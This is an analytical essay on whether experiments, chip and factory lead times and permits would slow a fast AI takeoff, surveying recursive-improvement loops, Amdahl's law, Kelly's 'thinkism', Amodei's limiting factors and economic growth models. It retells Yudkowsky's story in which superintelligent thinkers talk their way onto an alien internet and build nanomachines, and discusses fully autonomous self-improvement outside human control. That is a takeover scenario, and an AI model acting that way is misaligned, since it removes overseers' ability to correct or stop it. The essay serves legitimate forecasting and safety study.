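# Physical and regulatory bottlenecks to a fast AI takeoff: experiments, manufacturing lead times and permits

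## What a fast takeoff is and where the physical world enters it

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff takes months to a year or two. People who expect one usually expect recursive improvement to drive it, with AI systems doing the research or production that yields better or more numerous AI systems, which then do more of this work. Much of the work is reasoning and programming, which faster machines could speed up. Building chip factories, connecting data centres to a power supply, running experiments and obtaining permits are harder to speed up, and researchers disagree about how much they would slow a takeoff.

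### Good's argument

The idea dates from 1965, when I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He argued that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make. Good wanted it built soon because he thought human survival depended on it.

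Good's argument depends mostly on the step that treats designing machines as an intellectual activity, but building them is only partly intellectual. To turn a design into a working successor, someone has to train a model, make a chip or build a factory, and then test whether the result works as hoped. The argument also leaves the pace open, since it would hold whether each generation of machines followed the last by an hour or by ten years.

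The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defined a fast takeoff as a passage from human-level intelligence to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, now consider that very unlikely. Compute, the computing capacity for training, running and experimenting on AI models, is limited, and a new leading model takes about three months to train. Even when they put very aggressive assumptions into a model of takeoff speeds, the takeoff lasts months. They add that, by the standards of the older discussion, language models were arguably already human-level in early 2025, and superintelligence had not followed. The remaining disagreement is therefore about whether a takeoff would last months or would last years or decades.

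Writers define the related terms "intelligence explosion" and "recursive improvement" more or less strictly. An intelligence explosion usually means very fast, accelerating AI progress caused by recursive improvement. Davidson and colleagues set no minimum speed, and they would count a case in which AI makes progress much faster once and the pace then holds steady. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines recursive improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) are stricter still, reserving the open-ended kind for systems that also change the standard by which they judge an improvement. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed study systems that improve against a fixed outside test. Recursive improvement has begun under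 the broad definition, but not under either of the strict ones.

### Three loops and their delays

Davidson and colleagues break Good's single loop into three, according to what the AI improves.

In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training methods and data while the stock of chips stays fixed. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months. Improvements made after the main training, such as fine-tuning, take much less time.

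In the chip technology loop, AI improves the design and manufacturing of chips so that each chip does more. This means taking over the research done at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which makes them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Better chips then improve AI, because more compute yields more capable models even if the software never changes. It also lets more copies of a model run at once, which is like hiring more researchers. A new design can go into production within weeks, but replacing the existing stock takes longer. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every 12 months, so Davidson and colleagues infer that printing as many chips as already exist would take about a year, or somewhat less if developers gave a larger share of new chips to their biggest training runs. An advance that depends on new printing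 machines takes longer still, since someone must first build and install them.

The chip production loop involves the most physical work. AI and robots build more chip factories, each of which takes years to complete. The factories make more chips for training better AI, which then designs better robots. In the extreme case, the robots also mine and transport the raw materials.

A loop is constrained by its strength as well as by delay. If doubling the research effort more than doubles the output, the next doubling has more than twice the resources to draw on and arrives sooner, so progress accelerates. If doubling the effort less than doubles the output, AI speeds up progress at first, but progress then slows. Davidson and colleagues give rough odds that each loop is strong enough to accelerate by itself. They also estimate how far each could go before it reaches physical limits, measured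 in effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it.

| Loop | Main delay | Odds that it accelerates by itself | Room to grow in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a model | About 50% | About 12 factors of ten |
| Chip technology | Many months to adopt a process and print a stock of chips | About 65% | About 6 factors of ten |
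| Chip production | Years to build a factory | About 80% | About 5 factors of ten with energy captured on Earth |

Davidson and colleagues call these numbers very rough, and the odds leave out regulation and conflict. Still, the pattern explains why physical bottlenecks matter so much to the debate. The software loop has the shortest delay but the lowest odds of continuing. If it is strong enough, a takeoff could run a long way before anyone opens a new factory. If it stalls, further progress has to come through hardware, at the pace hardware allows.

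They sketch three scenarios. In the gradual one, neither software nor chip technology is enough to accelerate progress, so growth starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024, and chip production eventually makes it very fast. In the bumpy one, software improves rapidly, then slows after a thousandfold gain in effective compute (roughly the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-3), and the hardware loops then start up slowly. In the rapid one, software improves by a factor of a million or more within months, and the resulting AI is good enough to shorten the hardware delays before software reaches its limits.

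### Why software would probably come first

Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can generate the data they need to automate it and have direct access to their own workflows. The short delay before software improvements take effect also gives anyone in a hurry a reason to start there. Chip research is harder to automate. Much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside firms that do not develop AI. The tasks are also more varied and the hardware experiments are physical, so it is harder to give an AI automatic feedback. Chip production adds manual work across the whole supply chain, and robotics has progressed more slowly than other parts of AI.

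Events so far fit this order. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, OpenAI announced an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The ability is uneven. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's agents in November completed only 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, although the intern can complete some that take days.

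People still choose the direction at both companies. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is sceptical and describes an experiment on this. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers that humans had submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and had human researchers grade the results. The agents coped with the engineering but did badly at using feedback and at giving up on an approach that had plainly failed. Even so, partial automation seems to speed up progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that the evaluation group METR found capabilities at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as in the year before, probably mostly because of AI.

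### Why waiting matters more as everything else speeds up

A bottleneck is an input whose shortage holds back the whole process, however plentiful the other inputs are. It is binding for as long as it holds the process back. The bottleneck can shift from one input to another. For example, when Claude began to produce much more code, Anthropic found that human review of the code had become the new constraint.

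Inputs can be slow in different ways, which affects how much extra intelligence or money could help. Lead time is the delay between deciding to obtain something, such as a chip factory or a turbine, and having it in use. Throughput is how much a process makes or tests per unit of time. Building ten chip factories at once instead of one gives ten times the throughput, but the first chip takes just as long to arrive. Serial time is the part of a delay spent on steps that must happen one after another, which extra workers cannot shorten. For example, concrete has to set before anyone can mount machinery on it. In a purer example from Anthropic's essay, no amount of intelligence can learn what a drug does over decades of use until those decades have passed.

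Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, shows what serial time does to a process when the rest of it speeds up. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the remainder stays as it was, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

A hypothetical 36-month project consists of 6 months of waiting that faster work cannot shorten and 30 months of work that AI could speed up. If AI makes the work ten times faster, it takes 3 months and the whole project takes 9, a fourfold gain. If the work is a hundred times faster, the project takes 6.3 months, a 5.7-fold gain. Even infinitely fast work would leave the 6-month wait, which limits the gain to sixfold. When the work runs ten times faster, the wait grows from a sixth of the schedule to two thirds, so shortening it becomes much more valuable. Halving the wait to 3 months would then cut the project from 9 months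 to 6, as much as infinitely fast work would.

The arithmetic is correct, but how it applies to a takeoff depends on further facts. The 6 months count in full only if engineers can do nothing useful while they wait. If they can prepare the next project during that time, a series of projects loses less time than the sum of the separate waits. The law also applies to a fixed project, whereas a clever enough planner might find another way to get the same result with less waiting.

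Delays also recur, because recursive improvement is a series of projects, each with its own wait. If each round of the software loop requires a new three-month training run that builds on the previous one, there can be at most four rounds a year, however fast the research between them. This limits the number of rounds but not the size of the improvement in each. Davidson and colleagues make the general point that a loop needs both short delays and large improvements per round to produce a sudden change.

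### The claim in dispute

Anthropic's essay lists the pace of chip fabrication, the expansion of the electricity grid and the bandwidth of connections between machines as possible limits on AI progress. It describes a stall as unlikely. In its most dramatic scenario, in which AI systems build their own successors, it expects the pace to depend entirely on the availability of compute or on how quickly AI finds ways to use compute more efficiently. Nearly everyone agrees that physical inputs matter, but they disagree about how much delay those inputs would cause. The argument that physical inputs would prevent a fast takeoff rests on four premises.

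1. Recursive improvement needs at least one input that is slow to arrive, for physical or legal reasons.
2. Other inputs, and more or better thinking in particular, cannot replace it.
3. Neither people nor AI can cut its delay by much.
4. Nobody will waive the rules that cause part of the delay.

The first premise looks easy to support for chip production but harder for software, where the existing stock of chips might be enough. Software ideas still need testing, though. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes how researchers and compute depend on each other: a researcher without compute cannot tell good ideas from bad ones, and chips sit idle or run pointless jobs unless someone thinks of experiments for them. The second premise concerns whether many AI researchers could get by with fewer or smaller experiments. Economists express this as an elasticity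 of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. If it is below one, the inputs are complements and the scarce one limits output, while if it is above one, they are substitutes and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

On the third premise, Davidson and colleagues lean towards the other side. They expect AI to take over the quick parts of each loop first, and they expect the resulting progress to shorten the slow parts, for instance through new techniques for building chip factories. They also think some of the slowest parts, such as basic materials science, contribute little to progress. If machines could build and run the factories that make more machines, physical production might compound too, which some writers call an industrial explosion.

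The fourth premise concerns choices. A legislature can shorten a permit process but not the time concrete takes to set, and rules differ between countries. Davidson and colleagues expect places with a strong industrial base and permissive regulation, such as China and the Gulf states, to play a larger part if a takeoff depends on building things.

The case against a fast takeoff requires a binding bottleneck in every loop that could produce such a takeoff, because a slow input that blocks chip production would not stop a takeoff that runs on software alone. The fourth premise is unnecessary where the physical delay is long enough by itself, because construction would still take years even if every rule were waived.

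## Arguments from principle: can thinking replace experiments?

The case against a fast takeoff depends on there being some input that thinking cannot replace, and the most familiar candidate is the experiment. The best-known version of this argument is *Thinkism* (2008), by Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*. Kelly accepted that people could probably build a machine smarter than themselves, perhaps well before 2045, but he denied that much would happen the day after.

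He was criticizing a story then popular among people who expected a "Singularity", a point at which self-improving AI makes progress too fast to follow. In the story, a new AI takes over the internet's unused computing power within hours. A few hours later it has worked out how artificial proteins fold. It emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories that make protein chains, and two days later a courier delivers the proteins. When mixed together, they assemble themselves into a tiny device that can build more advanced nanotechnology (molecular-scale machinery).

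Kelly called the mistake in this story "thinkism", the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. His argument has four premises.

1. The existing literature does not hold enough to explain how cells age or to design a working fusion reactor, so nobody can get there by reading it all and reasoning well.
2. The missing knowledge has to come from experiments, because thinking about what the data might be does not yield the data.
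3. Experiments run at the pace of the thing they study. A cell's metabolism does not quicken for a clever experimenter, and physicists a thousand times smarter would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider.
4. Simulation is only a partial escape, because someone has to check the simulation against the real thing at the real thing's pace.

Kelly concluded that there would be no instant discoveries in "the minute, hour, day or year" a smarter-than-human AI appears. His premises do weaken the courier story, but they don't support his claim about a whole year. That depends on how many experiments a problem needs and how long they last, and he gives no figures for either. He also hoped AI would speed up discovery significantly. His examples are cures, reactors and immortality, which are things people want from AI rather than steps in making better AI. An experiment in machine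 learning is a program running on chips, so the chips determine how fast it runs.

### Number, duration and sequence

Kelly's argument runs three questions together: how many experiments a problem needs, how long each one takes, and how many of them have to wait for the result of an earlier one. Suppose a project needs *N* experiments, each lasting a time *t*, and the laboratories can run *P* of them at once. Suppose also that the longest chain in which each experiment depends on the one before has *D* links. Then the project takes at least

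*t* × max(*D*, *N*/*P*)

A project of 1,000 two-week experiments would take 38 years if a lab ran them one at a time. With a hundred benches it would take 20 weeks, provided that no experiment depended on another. But if 26 of the experiments formed a chain in which each depended on the one before, the project would take a year even with a million benches. Only a shorter chain or shorter experiments would reduce that time. Faster thinking shortens only the pauses between experiments, so Amdahl's law limits the gain.

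Kelly's point about cells concerns *t*, while most of the replies to him concern *N* and *P*. This is one reason the two sides often seem not to address each other's arguments.

### How much one observation can teach

*That Alien Message* (2008), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on superintelligent AI, makes the classic case for needing fewer experiments. It slightly predates Kelly's essay and imagines a human race with an average IQ of 140. One night the stars begin to flicker, transmitting one bit a second. After about six weeks people have some 4.2 million bits, which encode a single frame showing another world. The next frame comes ten years later. By the third, physicists have a decent theory of how things move there. Much later they conclude that the beings in the picture are running our universe as a simulation and are not very intelligent. Humanity talks its way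 onto the aliens' internet, orders the local equivalent of proteins by mail and builds nanomachines. For the aliens, everything from the first conversation onward takes three days.

The story ends with the plot Kelly later mocked, but it is based on a mathematical point. One bit of evidence can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining hypotheses, weighted by probability. Picking one out of a million equally likely hypotheses therefore takes at least 20 bits, and a webcam delivers far more than that every second. Yudkowsky thought that even Einstein was far from using his data efficiently. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

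*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist, argues that Yudkowsky's claim about the apple is wrong, or at least misleading. At a webcam's precision, Newton's theory and Einstein's predict the same fall, so no analysis of the frames can favour either. Physicists had to measure Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight near the Sun to tell the theories apart. Yudkowsky has a partial defence, since he said only that relativity would be under consideration. He also stated the limit that applies here, that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

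So a better reasoner could think of the right hypothesis sooner and pick a more decisive test, which lowers *N* and perhaps *D* but doesn't change *t*. The thinkers in the story also have half a billion years to the aliens' three days, an advantage of about 60 billion to one. They can read the aliens' physics papers too, so they rely partly on experiments the aliens have already done.

*Think Twice* (2013), a direct response to Kelly, gives historical evidence that people overlook possible inventions for a long time. Ancient Egypt, Greece and Rome had what they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first well-documented flight was in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but telescopes date from the early 1600s. The Antikythera mechanism, an astronomical calculator with about 30 bronze gears, was made in the Greek world around 100 BC, and nothing of similar complexity appeared for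 1,400 years.

These examples are suggestive, but they were chosen with hindsight. The need for better glass, more wealth or more craftsmen might explain the delays as well as a lack of insight does, and *Think Twice* acknowledges this for the gears. In another of its examples, half the respondents in a study recognised Napoleon in a portrait of six by seven pixels, or about 168 bits, because they already knew what he looked like. A small observation is much more informative when it can be combined with many earlier ones. This helps an AI that has read everything, but not if it is working in an area nobody has studied.

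### Faster, smaller and simulated experiments

*Think Twice* also disputes that experiments must run at the usual rate. Researchers could run them faster, use less material, run more in parallel and choose them better. The paper describes a screening machine that performs 1,536 chemical tests at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each compound. A warehouse of such machines would greatly increase *P*, but each test would take as long as before.

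Making things smaller can sometimes shorten *t* as well. A grain of diamond takes much less time to fall across a microscopic vacuum chamber than a weight takes to fall from the Tower of Pisa. But ten cells divide no faster than a million. *Think Twice* suggests building chemical networks that imitate a cell's processes at higher speed. That might work, but researchers would first have to show that the networks behave like the cell, which would require experiments on the cell itself.

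The same difficulty affects simulation generally. Kelly is right that a model needs checking in real time. *Think Twice* replies that each part of a model needs checking only until people trust it, after which a computer can run it as fast and as often as anyone likes. Engineers already design bridges this way, calculating from known laws instead of building trial bridges. The method depends on knowing the laws, having enough computing power and staying within the range of conditions that earlier tests covered.

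Living cells do not yet meet the first two conditions. *Think Twice* describes simulations of a few hundred atoms over a few microseconds, while a human cell contains about 100 trillion atoms. Faster computers will narrow that gap, but the last condition is harder to meet, because a new drug or manufacturing process is often valuable for doing something earlier tests did not cover. Simulation therefore helps most when thousands of trials can share one well-tested model and least on the first trial of something new.

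AI research is unusual because its experiments are already computations. A small trial model is a real model, so there is no separate natural object to check it against, though researchers still have to ask whether a small run predicts a large one. The biological form of Kelly's third premise therefore doesn't apply to the software loop, where the premise applies only as a limit on chips.

### Three test cases

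The reply to Kelly is strongest on protein structure. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts a protein's folded shape from its chemical sequence, and it earned its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs Anthropic, treats it as a proof of principle and points out that it far outperformed decades of careful physics modelling. AlphaFold could predict new structures without laboratories having to determine each one first.

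AlphaFold learned from a public archive of well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined by experiment and deposited since 1971. Its predictions refute the strong claim that no amount of thinking can get new answers out of old data, but they depended on those earlier experiments. One step of the courier story also seems much less far-fetched than it did in 2008, since predicting a fold now takes very little time and related systems design new proteins. But knowing the shape of each protein is far from enough to predict what a mixture of them will build.

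Kelly's argument is stronger in particle physics, where physicists have many ingenious theories and too little accelerator data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help drastically, except by speeding up the construction of a bigger accelerator. Yudkowsky's own limit implies the same, since existing data cannot distinguish between theories that agree about everything anyone has measured. Progress would then have to wait for the accelerator to be built. A takeoff could probably happen without this knowledge, though, since none of the three loops obviously depends on a new theory of particles.

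Ageing is harder to judge. Kelly expected the problem to take many generations of experiments on living organisms, and a trial that follows people into old age takes decades. *Think Twice* proposes an easier target, repairing damage faster than it builds up, which might not require a full understanding of the cell. That could reduce *N*, but researchers would still have to find out whether the treated people live longer.

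Amodei instead suggests reducing *t* with reliable biomarkers of ageing, measurements that quickly show whether a treatment is slowing the process. Researchers could test candidate biomarkers against records of people already followed for decades, without waiting that long again. However, old records cannot show whether a biomarker stays reliable under a new drug, because the drug might improve the reading without slowing ageing. Amodei recognises this problem and asks for biomarkers that remain reliable when people optimise for them. Until someone confirms this for a given biomarker, part of the original wait remains.

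### Marginal returns to intelligence

More broadly, Amodei proposes asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and on what timescale. He calls this the marginal return to intelligence, by analogy with the returns to labour or capital. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. He rejects both the idea that AI would transform the world in seconds or days and the idea that data and social obstacles would prevent it from adding much. He guesses that five factors limit what intelligence can do.

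| Limiting factor | Amodei's example | What intelligence might still do, in his view |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals run at a fixed speed, and experiments often build on earlier ones | Learn from cells in a dish what now takes live animals |
| Need for data | Too little accelerator data in particle physics | Help build a bigger accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Chaotic systems, such as three bodies orbiting one another | Predict only slightly further ahead |
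| Constraints from humans | Trial rules, habits, the behaviour of governments | Improve the trial system, or help create places with less bureaucracy |
| Physical laws | The speed of light, the minimum energy for erasing a bit | Nothing |

The last column matters most for a takeoff. Amodei expects these factors to limit intelligence severely at first, but he expects intelligence to "route around" them later, and he treats only the physical laws as absolute. He says the key question is how fast intelligence gets around the other factors.

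His evidence comes from biology, where he estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of progress. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many of the discoveries began as cheap side projects, and many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

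CRISPR is weaker evidence than he suggests. Researchers spent some of those years finding out what the system does. Experiments showed only in 2007 that it protects bacteria against viruses, and only in 2011 did researchers identify a second RNA molecule that the gene-editing version relies on. Smarter researchers might have run those experiments in 1995, but they would still have needed them to learn how the system works.

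From this Amodei guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times faster, compressing 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He is open to the possibility of 1,000 years' progress in those 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years' progress in a single year. These views are compatible because a minimum time for the first results doesn't limit how many results can arrive together. He thinks *P* could become huge, because many discoveries are independent of one another, but that *D* × *t* can't fall below some number of years, because experiments and hardware designs need a certain number of tries.

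Critics of the essay object that the AI Amodei describes is oddly limited. It is millions of copies, each smarter than a Nobel laureate and working 10 to 100 times faster than a person, but it seems to stay at about that level for the whole period. Much smarter and more numerous systems could devote more thought to a single obstacle than civilisation ever has. They could also develop robots that do laboratory work faster than human hands. Anyone confident of a long delay has to be confident that neither the extra thought nor the robots would avoid it.

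Amodei answers in a footnote that he expects AI to go on improving itself, but thinks this will affect other sciences less than people imagine because their remaining limits are not limits of intelligence. This is persuasive for *t*, since a cell that takes a day to divide will take a day however intelligent the scientist is. It is much less persuasive for *N* and *D*, because the number of steps human scientists needed is only an upper bound on the number a better scientist would need, and nobody knows how far below it the true minimum lies.

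Amodei kept this framework in his 2026 essays but shifted the emphasis. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, he repeated that the response time of the physical world might limit AI, and added that AI could speed up the development of robots and then control them (Amodei 2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he wrote that AI simulation or analysis may soon replace slow experiments in many steps of drug testing, such as predicting toxicity and choosing doses. He worried that regulators would slow progress by continuing to require tests that are no longer needed.

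The biggest change concerns AI itself. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) still gave 5 to 10 years for curing most major diseases, but reported that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. By November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) was calling for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. This call suggests that he doesn't expect the five factors to slow the software loop enough by themselves. It doesn't contradict the 2024 footnote, which was about science outside AI.

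### Feedback from use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, focus on the slow experiments outside the laboratory. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they regard as both transformative and normal technologies. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, describes their four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people adopt the products, and organisations and laws slowly adapt. According to *Prospect*, they expect AI to take decades to transform most fields. Hospital systems for predicting conditions such as sepsis have often failed in real use, and self-driving cars repeatedly met situations that nobody had prepared them for.

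Slow adoption would not by itself slow invention, since a laboratory could keep inventing while its customers caught up. The argument therefore also has to show that research depends on use. Narayanan argues in slides for a World Bank conference that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, so adoption puts a "speed limit on innovation". Developers of self-driving cars, for example, discover rare situations by driving, but they can't drive widely until the car handles most situations safely. Each expansion of service therefore has to wait for lessons from the previous one. This makes *D* long, and more computing power shortens it only if a simulator can generate rare situations that developers haven't yet met on the road.

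One reply is that AI research supplies its own feedback. A company that improves a coding model can use it on its own code the same afternoon and check the results with automatic tests, and a failed experiment kills nobody. In *AI 2027*, a forecast scenario that *Lab vs. Life* contrasts with the Princeton view, superintelligence emerges in relative isolation inside a laboratory. The reply works for the software loop to the extent that a laboratory can test the skills needed to improve AI. It works less well for the hardware loops, since one learns to run a chip factory by working in one.

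In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one that recursive self-improvement might bring. The framework therefore describes how AI spreads if no fast takeoff happens, and is not an independent reason to think that none will.

Narayanan gives a separate reason in a 2026 note on Anthropic's figures for the automation of its own work. He argues that handing tasks to AI is several steps short of faster progress, and even further from an intelligence explosion. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all of their code, but they ship products only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. He expects people to remain a bottleneck because they will keep the work that is hard to specify as a task. The doubling of pace that METR found at Anthropic is evidence against part of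 this argument because it concerns progress and not just output, though it is still far from an intelligence explosion.

Narayanan also thinks the human bottleneck is essential for people to stay in control, and he would regulate fully closed-loop self-improvement to protect it. The bottleneck will last only as long as companies choose to keep it or governments require them to.

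## Growth models with an input that cannot be hurried

Amodei's question, how much extra intelligence is worth when something else stays scarce, is a familiar one in economics. Economists usually approach it with a production function, a formula that gives output for any quantities of the inputs. The standard choice for this problem keeps the elasticity of substitution constant:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

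Here Y is output, K is the slow input (such as chips, laboratories or factories) and L is AI labour. The weight a is between 0 and 1 and reflects how much the slow input matters at the start. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r), so the inputs are complements if r is negative and substitutes if r is between 0 and 1.

### How high the ceiling is

If a is 0.5 and both inputs start at 1, output also starts at 1. Suppose AI labour then grows without limit while the slow input stays fixed. If r is negative, L^r shrinks towards zero and output approaches a^(1/r). At r = −1 this limit is 0.5^(−1), so output can at most double. At r = −0.2 it is 0.5^(−5), so output can rise up to 32-fold.

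| Elasticity | r | Output with 10 times the AI labour | With 100 times | With a million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −2.33 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | None |

Complements always impose a ceiling on output, but its height depends on r, which is hard to measure. If AI labour rises by 10%, output rises by 4.8% at r = −1 and by 4.9% at r = −0.2. An economist would need extremely clean data to tell those apart, yet the ceiling is sixteen times as high at r = −0.2. Even doubling AI labour raises output by 33% at r = −1 and by 40% at r = −0.2. The difference becomes obvious only after one input has far outgrown the other.

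Amdahl's law is the special case r = −1, where a fixed list of steps has to happen one after another. A team that can rearrange its steps, or do fewer of the slow ones, has a higher elasticity than the law implies.

The ceiling also rises in proportion to K, so doubling the chips or laboratories doubles it, and in the long run output grows as fast as the slow input does. If Y is the pace of research, a twofold ceiling means research can go at most twice as fast, but discoveries still accumulate year after year.

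### Baumol's disease and the singularity

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applied this reasoning to AI. It built on William Baumol's 1967 observation that when an industry's productivity rises quickly, as in farming, its products become cheap and it shrinks as a share of the economy, while industries that improve slowly take up a growing share. Economists call this the cost disease, and it means that growth ends up depending on whatever is essential and hard to improve.

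In their model, the economy consists of many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them is below one. People do each task until machines take it over. Because every task is essential, the ones people still do are weak links that limit output. If a constant fraction of the remaining tasks is automated each year, the economy can settle into steady growth in which labour still earns about two thirds of all income, even though people do a vanishing share of the tasks.

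The more dramatic results come from automating research. Suppose an AI improves itself, and its ability A grows according to

dA/dt = A^(1+φ)

where φ captures whether earlier advances make later ones easier. If φ is positive, the growth rate rises with A, and A becomes infinite at a finite date, after a time equal to 1 divided by φ times the initial growth rate. With initial growth of 10% a year and φ = 0.5, that takes 20 years. Nobody should take the infinity literally. It means that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the equation stops it. If φ is negative, each advance makes the next one harder and growth slows down, even with no people involved.

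Aghion and colleagues distinguished an explosion in intelligence from an explosion in output. They split tasks into cognitive and physical ones and assumed that the AI's cognitive ability explodes. If physical tasks are essential to production, this may do little to raise output directly. Output then explodes only if the AI also speeds up innovation in physical tasks and physical productivity has no hard maximum.

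They described three bottlenecks that could stop an explosion. Some essential task may resist automation. Good ideas may run out, which they compared to fishing, where a better fisherman doesn't change what is in the pond. Or an essential input may hardly improve, however clever the AI is. For example, computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have become only modestly more efficient, partly because Carnot's theorem limits how much of its heat an engine can turn into work.

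### Fitting the model to American data

The 2017 work did not settle the numbers. Charles Jones (one of the two Joneses above) and Tonetti try to estimate them from the history of US automation in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). In their version, either a machine or a person can do any task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Firms switch to the machine just when the two cost the same, so the switch itself brings no gain. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving quickly and the person would not have.

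No statistical agency records what share of tasks machines have taken over, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list each industry's essential tasks and judge how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. Across private business, the automated share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023, with machines taking over roughly 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. They combined this with official productivity data and estimated that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. In the computer industry the gap was 9.5 points. If automation had stopped in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened.

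Jones and Tonetti rightly call the ChatGPT measurement "heroic". When they halve the automation rate as a check, the estimated gap for private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. It is hard to doubt that machines improve faster than people, but the estimate of how much faster depends heavily on ChatGPT's judgement of what factories and offices were like in 1957.

They use 0.3 for the elasticity across tasks. Published estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and in their model those are upper bounds on the elasticity across tasks. They also point out that computers' share of income has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though the number of transistors in use has grown enormously. The share should have risen if the elasticity were above one.

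### Infinitely productive software

Their best-known result asks what would happen if AI made software infinitely productive and nothing else changed. If a group of tasks accounts for a share s of the economy and the elasticity is σ, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

This is the same ceiling as before, with a equal to 1 − s. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so infinite software would raise output by 2% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by just under 1% at 0.3.

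Jones and Tonetti then do the same for all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy. Their March draft gives a gain of 18%. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the published version of a companion essay by Jones gives 19%, which matches the formula. The result again depends mostly on the elasticity. At 0.5 the gain would be 50%, and at 0.75 output would more than triple.

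This calculation leaves out the main thing people expect from AI in a takeoff, which is new ideas. It holds every other task fixed, so the infinitely productive thinkers never design a better robot or a cheaper chip. It's a good answer to anyone who thinks that free code alone would make everybody rich, but a model of recursive improvement has to let AI produce ideas.

### A slow explosion

In the full model, spending on research produces ideas, ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti call this a flywheel. They run two versions of the model and consider three endings for each: people always keep 3% of the tasks, machines eventually do all of them, or the human share approaches zero without reaching it.

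In the version that continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be at steady growth. The three endings look the same for the next 75 years, so we could not tell from decades of growth statistics which one was coming.

In the faster version, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The numbers are provisional. The January draft by Jones and Tonetti had put the 2060 gain in the slower version at 19%. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, reports a 75-year delay before any explosion. May slides for Jones's talk at a Stanford reunion show growth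 reaching 13% in the fastest version.

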